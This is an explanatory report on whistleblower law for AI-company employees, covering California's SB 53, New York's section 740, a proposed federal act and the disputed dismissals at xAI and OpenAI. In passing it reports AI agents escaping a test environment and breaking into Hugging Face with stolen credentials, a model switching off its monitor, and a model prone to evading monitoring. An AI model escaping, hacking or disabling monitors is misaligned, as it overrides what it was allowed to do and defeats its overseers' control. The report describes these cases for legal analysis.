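*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a company whose new model can, with some jailbreaking, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff think attackers can easily bypass, misrepresents its test results in public, and releases the model. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her.

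In California she has to identify a violation of law, and the danger itself may not be one. Bullock and Arnold think a creative prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, but that it is highly uncertain whether the company's behaviour is illegal. The false public statements are her best argument, particularly because SB 53 made some false statements about catastrophic risk illegal. If the company had said nothing in public, she might have no claim under section 1102.5.

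In New York, she could be protected even if the company had not violated any law. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* sets out the statute, which also protects reports of anything the company does that an employee reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An attack that cut power to hospitals would surely qualify. An attack that only emptied bank accounts might not, because the test concerns health and safety, not money.

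Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, New York's law has covered reports of either a violation or a danger to the public. Before then, it required both, and New York courts routinely dismissed claims about illegal conduct that did not endanger public health.

New York's law is weaker than California's in other ways. Before going to the agency, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She can skip this if the danger is imminent and serious, if she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Here, the staff's doubts about the safeguards might satisfy the last exception, but she would be safer with a dated email. The company can also defend itself by showing that it acted for another reason, and it does not need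 clear and convincing evidence to do so. If a court finds her claim baseless, it can order her to pay the company's legal fees.

New York's test suits AI better because nobody can write a specific law against an undiscovered danger, but California's procedure is better once an employee has a violation to report. Employees usually cannot choose between them, since the law that applies depends mostly on where they work.

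### Other gaps

California's protection also has a gap for people who are not employees. Suppose a company pays an independent contractor to attack its model before release, she reports that the company has falsified her results, and it ends her contract. Section 1102.5 would not help her, although LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is legally an employee. A staffing agency worker may have more protection, because the statute also applies to businesses that use an agency's workers. New York protects individual contractors unless they employ others. Neither state's law clearly protects an outside evaluation company that loses a client after reporting unfavorable results.

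Duty speech is less of a problem in these two states than elsewhere because both statutes, like Sarbanes-Oxley, protect a disclosure even if making it was part of the employee's job. A safety tester in California therefore does not lose protection just because the company pays her to find faults. But if she files 200 fault reports a year, she may struggle to show which of them disclosed a violation of law and which one led to her dismissal.

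None of the five statutes mentions unvested shares, so it is unclear how much a court would award for them. Ganz and Koch think a court might include them in double back pay. By their figures, an engineer at Anthropic earns roughly $240,000 to $312,000 a year in cash, so double back pay for a year out of work would be $480,000 to $624,000. If the court also counted the shares, the award would be about $1.1 million.

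Visas are a more urgent problem than money. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave, but a retaliation case can take years. In California she can ask a court for a temporary order giving her the job back while the case continues, but she may not get one in time. New York's statute treats a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation, but it does not extend the visa of someone who has lost her job. Ganz and Koch propose temporary permission to stay for dismissed whistleblowers, which would require a change in federal law.

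Finally, none of the five statutes lists journalists among the people to whom an employee may report. If a safety researcher gave a newspaper proof that her company had lied to a regulator, the company could dismiss her for the leak, even if the story was true. If she had gone to the regulator first, that report would still be protected, but the leak would give the company the independent reason for dismissal it needs at the fourth step of her claim.

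## Laws written for AI employees

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, protects employees who report violations of the law, so it is of little use when a dangerous decision is legal. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, narrows this gap. It gives frontier developers new legal duties, and any employee may report a breach of them. It also lets some employees report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law.

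### What employees may report under SB 53

Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), usually within 15 days. Frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

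Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a breach of these duties, whatever her job, because a breach of SB 53 is a violation of the law. A covered employee (someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) also has protection if she reports that a catastrophic risk from the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety. She needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to identify a broken rule.

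A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
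- evade the control of its developer or user

| | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| What she may report | A breach of SB 53 or any other law | The same, plus a danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The same for a breach; the Attorney General or a federal authority for a danger |
| Recipients inside the company | Managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem | The same for a breach; managers, and covered employees with that authority, for a danger |
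| Anonymous internal channel | No guaranteed access | Guaranteed access at large frontier developers |

OES receives the companies' own incident reports, but it is not a listed recipient of covered employees' reports of danger. LawAI calls this unusual, and doubts that "a federal authority", which is on the list, includes members of Congress. A covered employee who wants to write to a senator about a danger would be safer reporting it to the Attorney General first.

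If the company retaliates, the employee can sue it herself, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce the company's other duties under SB 53. The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. If she asks for a temporary order giving her the job back, the judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An order stays in force while the company appeals.

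### The anonymous internal channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and breaches anonymously. Each month it must tell the person who reported how the investigation is going and what the company has done. At least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

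These rules make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a report, but the board may not see the report for three months, which is too late if it concerns a release two weeks away. An employee with an urgent concern may need to contact a senior manager or the Attorney General as well.

SB 53 does not specify who should run the reporting channel. LawAI points out that the company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. SB 53 also does not forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. If only 30 people can use the channel and the report describes one experiment, the company can probably guess who wrote it.

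SB 53 lets any covered employee use the anonymous reporting channel in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee honestly misreads a chart in a way a reasonable colleague would have noticed, and the company works out who reported it and demotes her, she may have no claim under SB 53, even though she was entitled to use the channel.

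### Three invented reports

For example, a large frontier developer might promise in its framework to test, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and then release a model without running the test. If an engineer on the billing team finds out and tells the Attorney General, section 1102.5 protects him, because it covers every employee and failing to follow the framework is a violation. The Attorney General can sue the company for up to $1 million.

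His position would be weaker if the company had made the promise only in a blog post. Breaking that promise would violate SB 53 only if the post was materially false or misleading, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that meant to run the test but ran out of time might not have broken any rule. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so employees should check which version applied on the day of the release. Since the framework is public, they can safely keep a copy.

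SB 53 lets covered employees report a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. LawAI notes that the wording implies that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report, but serious injuries also count toward the total. For example, if a covered employee who studies chemical weapons estimates that a model could help an attacker kill 40 people and seriously injure 15 others, the total is 55, and she can report the risk. Most attacks that killed 40 people would probably seriously injure at least 11 others, which is enough to pass the threshold.

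How she arrived at 40 also matters. If she multiplied a 1 percent chance of success by 4,000 deaths, the possible harm is far above the threshold. The question is then whether a 1 percent chance is a "material" risk, and SB 53 does not define "material". She should report the range of outcomes and their probabilities as well as the average.

If an employee is confident that an attack would kill about 40 people and injure few others, SB 53 does not protect her report of the danger. To be protected, she would also need to find a breach, such as the company leaving out a safeguard that its framework required. New York's section 740 would suit her better because it has no minimum number of victims.

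Suppose a company pays an independent contractor to attack its model before release. She finds that the model can escape its controls, warns the company, and loses her contract. SB 53 does not protect her, because it covers only employees. She can still call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline or use OES's public mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents. But OES does not have to review reports from the public, and neither route protects her income. If she has told a covered employee what she found, that employee can report it to the Attorney General with SB 53's protection.

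The San Francisco safety engineer whose model switched off its monitor is probably a covered employee. To report the danger itself, she would have to explain how a disabled monitor could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It may be easier to report a breach of the company's framework. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. If the company promises a working monitor there and keeps using the model without one, she can report that.

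### The case for narrow thresholds

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments removed this protection, including for auditors and outside red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its faults). The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing of the whistleblower rules to changes made between September 2 and 5, 2025. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, told the newspaper he could not recall the details.

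Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the newspaper that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies, and that companies' worries about trade secrets were legitimate. According to LawAI, another advantage is that the people responsible for safety incidents are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

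The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted an even narrower law. They argued that whistleblower law should protect only reports of illegal acts, because researchers working on new technology often disagree about what is risky. They considered even "specific and substantial danger" too subjective.

The trade-secret argument is weak for reports to officials, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing a report on. Excluding contractors also doesn't keep secrets from those who already know them. The business groups have a better point about clarity, since an employee can check a written rule more easily than she can estimate a danger. But this supports clear safety rules, not a threshold of 50 victims, because estimating how many victims a possible attack would have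 is at least as subjective as judging whether a danger is substantial.

Laws for other safety-critical industries don't set such thresholds. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, and found that the federal laws protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. These protections apply even though aircraft and car manufacturers also have trade secrets.

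### How serious are the flaws?

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of future harm, and an employee can report a skipped test on the day the company skips it. Some critics understate this protection, and the San Francisco Public Press's comparison classifies the law as offering none before harm occurs. The newspaper may have confused critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm, with the risks that covered employees may report.

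The definition of "covered employee" is a more serious problem. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court could limit the term to the team that handles catastrophic risks. Security staff have a good argument that they qualify, because the whistleblower section counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes any loss of property. A researcher who trains models and notices a danger by chance has a much weaker argument, even if she understands the danger better than anyone else in the company.

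Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice in the workplace or in writing each year. An employee who receives a personal notice has evidence that the company considers her covered. If she hasn't received one, she could ask the company in general terms who counts as covered, preferably before she has a concern.

The single-incident rule could exclude dangers that build up gradually. Suppose that copies of a model, acting without human direction, attacked 60 hospitals over a year and one patient died at each. A court might treat the attacks as one incident or as 60, each far below the threshold. LawAI identifies another gap that probably matters more. If a human directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk does not count as catastrophic, however large the damage. An employee who fears that criminals will jailbreak a model and use it against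 the power grid may therefore have to find a breach to report, such as a false statement about the model's safeguards.

SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful government activity can be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The exclusion matters more as frontier companies do more work for the military.

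A large developer that ignores its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty for retaliating against an employee who reports this is at most $10,000. The employee's own lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent, although Luskin points out that SB 53 does not specify back pay or compensatory damages and does not void arbitration agreements. An employee who reported a breach can also sue under section 1102.5, which offers damages and reinstatement. An employee who reported only a danger cannot rely on that section in the same way. LawAI expects the usual Labor Code remedies to apply to her too, but she would be among the first to test this in court.

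### What officials can do with a report

The Attorney General can sue the company if a report shows a breach but, according to LawAI, has no clear mandate to intervene if it shows only a danger. In that case, OES also has no clear power to make the company change its behaviour, and no federal agency has established authority over such risks. The Attorney General can pass a covered employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 does not require any of them to act.

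In the worst case, an employee could do everything right, convince the Attorney General's staff that a model is dangerous, and watch the company release it anyway. A call from the Attorney General's office could not legally force companies to hold a model back, but it would probably make most of them reconsider, especially if the employee's report contradicted their public statements.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the law puts too much of the burden on employees. Companies have to summarise their risk assessments, but do not have to report each specific danger they discover or act on it before it causes harm. Ganz and Koch suggest that OES could demand more detailed assessments. That would help, but SB 53 does not clearly give OES this power. It requires OES to set up a way for companies to submit their summaries, but does not mention OES deciding what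 the summaries must contain.

Officials also need to understand the reports. In AIWI's survey of frontier lab employees, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office has since announced it is hiring an AI expert. One expert could recognise a serious report but would struggle to test a company's claims about an unreleased model without access to it.

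LawAI criticises SB 53 for not guaranteeing confidentiality when employees report outside the company. The Attorney General's hotline does offer some confidentiality, because an older California law requires officials to keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review. Before giving their names, employees should ask what happens after that review.

### The first year

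The public does not yet know how many reports SB 53 has produced. Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised annual summaries of covered employees' reports. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who counts as a covered employee, and no penalty for retaliation under SB 53 appears to be public. A low number of reports would not prove that companies are safe, since employees may not know their rights or trust the officials.

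*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November study of how to implement SB 53, describes California as still at the beginning of that process. It treats some basic choices as open, such as which companies the law should cover and which incident reports officials should examine first. METR (2026) has published a short guide to the frontier AI laws for employees, which recommends consulting a lawyer before using an internal or external reporting channel.

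Outsiders also can't easily tell which companies qualify, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. By July, METR's guide listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that SB 53 and similar laws govern. The revenue of xAI's owner, SpaceX, counts towards the $500 million threshold, so xAI's employees should also have the right to an anonymous channel.

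California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions. This could greatly affect employees, because a company whose largest model was dangerous but trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law.

### The proposed federal act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect far more people because it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, not only frontier developers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792, and the House version is H.R. 3460.

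Under the bill, employees could report an "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of victims, and a reasonable belief is enough. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

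The bill would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress, and to managers and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists.

A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows up to six years for a court case, or three years from when she learned the key facts if that is sooner. Waiting that long would be risky, though, because the bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law that allows only 90 days to file with the department.

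An employee who won under the bill would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal fees. Someone who lost $300,000 in pay would receive $600,000 before interest and other damages. Like the existing statutes, the bill does not mention unvested shares.

Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, including an agreement that requires a whistleblower to go through arbitration before seeking relief. A company could still ask her to sign such an agreement, but could not use it to keep her retaliation claim from the Department of Labor or a court.

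In the three invented reports, the researcher who expected 40 deaths would have protection under this bill if the company had failed to respond properly, and so would the contractor. The billing engineer might not, because skipping the promised test violates a California law and the bill covers violations of federal law. He would have to argue that the company had deceived customers or investors, or that releasing an untested model was a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger. Employees in California would therefore still need SB 53 even if Congress passed the bill.

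The bill protects individuals, so an outside evaluation company that lost a client after an unfavourable report would probably have no claim. Businesses could reasonably complain that "appropriately respond" is vague, particularly since the bill would apply to employers with no experience of AI safety. Courts would have to decide what the phrase means case by case.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

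### New York and Illinois

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the state legislature first passed protected employees and contractors, but the final one has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees there have to rely on section 740. The omission matters less because section 740 already covers dangers as well as violations.

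Illinois followed California's law more closely. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and the whistleblower rules take effect on January 1, 2027. They require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires the same, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these requirements as an advance on California.

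The laws differ mainly in who may receive a report. In Illinois, covered employees can report a danger to the state's emergency management agency, which is not on California's list, or to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The Illinois act also forbids retaliation against employees who disclose a violation of the act in good faith, and this provision names no permitted recipients. METR thinks it may protect disclosures to the press or the public. If courts agree, an Illinois employee would be protected if she gave a newspaper evidence that her company had broken its framework. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect that disclosure. Until a court decides, relying on the Illinois provision would be a considerable risk.

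CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But most employees of frontier companies work in California, so changes to SB 53 would affect many more of them.

### Could federal law override SB 53?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against a "patchwork" of state AI rules. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it told the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws and threatened to withhold money for internet access from states that kept them. The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself; a court would have to strike the law down or Congress override it. In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* still described the future of such laws as unclear.

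Ganz and Koch warn that a moratorium on state AI laws would remove insiders' ability to speak up, but the effect would depend on the moratorium's wording. Their warning holds for SB 53's protections, which apply only to AI developers and would be an obvious target. Section 1102.5 covers every industry, so it would probably survive, and employees could still report fraud or other violations of general law.

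Congress could also cancel companies' duties under SB 53 but leave its whistleblower section in force. Covered employees would still be protected for reporting catastrophic risks. But the billing engineer would lose his protection for reporting the skipped test, because the company would no longer have a legal duty to follow its framework. Employees in New York would lose less, since section 740 applies to all industries.

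## Two disputed dismissals: xAI in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, fired an engineer, Devin Kim, in September 2025. About a year later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All four say they lost their jobs because of their work on safety or with outside safety researchers. OpenAI denies this, and xAI had no immediate comment when Kim sued. California law governs Kim's case and probably the other three. No court is known to have ruled on any of the four dismissals, so much of the evidence comes from only one side.

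### Devin Kim's allegations

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, under the co-founder Jimmy Ba. His account of what followed comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in Santa Clara County on June 9, 2026. He says he gave these warnings about Grok, the company's chatbot:

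- In December 2024 he told Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety had too few resources.
- In January 2025 he told Hendrycks that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He raised similar issues with Ba.
- In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests for biological risks, and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.
- In August 2025 he sent the legal department a written report on racial discrimination in Grok's answers. Ba received a copy.
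- On Friday, September 12, 2025, he briefed Musk on this work.

Kim alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings in the week of September 15. That Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected, and Ba had Kim end the call. That night Kim asked Musk for his job back but got no reply.

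Nobody disputes that in July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. But only Kim's side has described the private conversations and the dismissal.

Kim also sued SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. He filed three days before SpaceX listed its shares, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No formal answer, ruling or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026, but early filings in a county court often go unreported.

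### Did Kim report a violation of law?

Kim's main claim is under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute. He needs reasonable cause to believe that he disclosed a violation of law, and his lawyers name several possible violations. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a blog post by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, overstates the statute's scope by describing it as also covering threats to public health or safety.

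For Kim's warnings about weapons, they rely on a federal law against distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. They argue that xAI "knew or had reason to know" that some users intended violence, but the provision they cite requires actual knowledge of the recipient's intent, which a chatbot developer rarely has. Kim's most serious warnings therefore have a weak legal basis, although he needs only a reasonable belief that xAI committed the crime, not proof.

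For Kim's warnings about bias, they cite a section of the California Government Code under which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. The wording is closer to a statement of principle than to an enforceable prohibition. The section may be more useful for his separate claim that xAI fired him in violation of public policy.

Consumer-protection law is probably a better fit. Kim says he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. A court could compare what xAI told customers with what Kim wrote in his August report. His argument will be much stronger if xAI made specific claims about bias than if it only used slogans about seeking the truth.

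Timing is another difficulty. Kim says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, but xAI could reply that he was predicting violations, not disclosing them. His August report avoids this problem because it described how Grok was already behaving.

One allegation in the complaint involves a more definite legal duty. Kim says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented the model Grok Code 1 to avoid safety tests that European Union rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. But section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, not European law, and Kim does not say that he reported the incident.

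Kim's choice of recipients should cause him little trouble, since they included his supervisor, the head of legal and Musk. It should not matter either that he was working full-time on the safety team when he wrote the August report, because the statute also protects disclosures made as part of an employee's job.

### What would show Ba's motive?

Kim's lawyers also sued under section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of protected activity. The 90 days before September 15 began on June 17, 2025. That period includes Kim's July proposals, his August report and his meeting with Musk, but not his December and January warnings. If a court finds that only the earlier warnings disclosed a violation, he loses the presumption.

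The timing helps Kim, since Ba fired him on the first working day after Kim briefed Musk and just before the planned demonstration. Kim also says Hendrycks told him that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Shifting explanations are useful evidence of a hidden motive, but Hendrycks would have to testify about that conversation. xAI would probably question Hendrycks's independence, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit.

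If Kim shows that his reports contributed to the dismissal, xAI must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. xAI could start that defence with Ba's remark that the project was "not working out", but it would need records from before September 15 that criticised Kim's work for reasons unrelated to his warnings. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces a cheerful post of October 3, 2025, in which Kim announced that September had been his last month and praised what his team had built. xAI might also cite this post, but it is weak evidence, because people who have just lost a job have good reasons to be polite in public.

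Kim alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba defied him. xAI could use this to argue that the company itself welcomed warnings. However, an employer is generally responsible when a manager uses its authority to fire someone.

Kim wants compensation for his lost shares as well as his lost pay, so his lawyers added a contract claim that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. California courts are most receptive to such claims when a company withholds pay that an employee has already earned, and unvested shares are harder to describe as already earned.

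### Why SB 53 could not help Kim

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after Ba fired Kim, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not apply to earlier dismissals, and Kim's lawyers did not cite it.

If SB 53 had been in force, it would have strengthened about half of Kim's case. From July 2025 he was helping the safety team collect data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so he would probably have been a covered employee. He could have reported a danger from these risks to his manager without naming any law that xAI had broken. SB 53 would not have covered his findings on racial bias, because discrimination is not a catastrophic risk under the law. He would still have needed section 1102.5 for the August report, the best documented of his warnings.

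### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation.

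The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the people, the organisation or the information, according to Common Dreams. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and each described the dismissal on X.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason for dismissal that the researcher reports | Researcher's reply |
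|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work across companies on keeping models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | Safety research; she coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development | She accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by mistake |

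They also denied telling the news site The Information about new model designs that are harder to monitor. According to Financial Express, they said in the letter that Balesni had coordinated his outside contacts with board members and executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They added that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

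OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express (2026), which printed the statement in full, noted that OpenAI gave no further information about the violations. Huo reported that OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

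The two accounts contradict each other on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI's silence about the details proves little, because employers usually keep personnel matters private and could face a defamation claim if they got an accusation wrong. But without those details, outsiders cannot test the company's explanation. The Wall Street Journal has since linked the dismissals to chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The full messages would be much better evidence than either side's description of them.

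### Warnings inside OpenAI

Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Some newer designs do more of their reasoning where no one can read it.

Unlike Kim, the OpenAI researchers can rely on SB 53, and their jobs probably make them covered employees. If Korbak told a manager that a particular model could evade OpenAI's control and cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires, he has a good argument that the disclosure was protected. A general objection to a line of research would probably be too vague to qualify.

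Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised the same concern about three weeks before the dismissals became public. In a letter published on September 9, it asked OpenAI why it had released Astra, a model that the company admitted was less monitorable and more prone to trying to evade monitoring. This makes it easier to show that Korbak's belief was reasonable, but harder to show that OpenAI hid the problem. A warning can still count as a disclosure if the employer already knew, because the California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that section 1102.5 covers reports of known violations.

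Wang argued for pacing, a term also used in an open letter that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed in July. But advice to slow down is an opinion about policy, and neither statute protects it unless it also discloses a violation or a specific danger. To bring a whistleblower claim, she would have to identify a more concrete warning. A court could, however, check her account of the email more easily than it could resolve the dispute over METR. IT records should show whether she asked for her access to be removed, and the executive could confirm whether she reported her mistake immediately.

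The October letter cannot be the protected disclosure for any of the three, since OpenAI had already fired them when they wrote it.

### Talking to METR

California law probably does not protect reports to METR, because METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI. OpenAI had invited METR's staff to investigate, but section 1102.5 refers to "another employee" with authority to investigate, and METR's staff were not OpenAI employees. The federal immunity for trade secrets does not cover disclosures to evaluators either.

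If an employee in Korbak's job discovered that OpenAI had given California officials a false account of the break-in, the law would protect her for telling her manager or the Attorney General. It would probably not protect her for telling METR's investigators, even though OpenAI had appointed her to answer their questions and they would understand the evidence better than most officials.

California's protection for disclosures made as part of an employee's job does not make METR a protected recipient. Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job is more useful as evidence about why OpenAI fired him. If OpenAI told him to work with METR and set no clear limits, it will struggle to show that it would have fired him for those conversations alone.

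OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in limiting what its employees disclose. Permission to discuss one incident does not cover everything an employee knows, and a company that could not enforce such limits would probably give fewer evaluators access. The outcome may therefore depend on the exact limits OpenAI set and on whether Korbak and Balesni knew them.

If one of the researchers proves that an internal warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI must meet the same demanding standard as xAI. OpenAI said in its statement that many of its staff work productively with outside safety organisations, so the researchers' lawyers would ask whether any of them had shared similar information and kept their jobs. The company also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so the lawyers would ask why that did not cover Wang, who describes opening the email as such a mistake.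 Documents showing when OpenAI began its investigation, and who asked for it, would support the company if the investigation followed a security alert, or the researchers if it followed an argument about monitoring.

### The reaction in Congress

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said on October 1 that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and that he would demand transparency. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Such letters put pressure on a company but have no power to reinstate dismissed employees.

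Casar's use of "whistleblowers" may also give a false impression of the researchers' legal position. They say they took safety concerns to people who could act on them, which could make them whistleblowers in the ordinary sense even if they made no legally protected disclosure. News coverage in October mentioned no lawsuit or settlement, but that is weak evidence about the strength of their case, since an employee generally has three years to sue under section 1102.5 and settlements are often confidential.

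### The Aschenbrenner precedent

OpenAI had previously fired a safety researcher over outside contacts. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted both among eight safety-minded employees who had recently left.

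In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said that an earlier memo to board members about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI told The New York Times that his concerns had not led to his dismissal.

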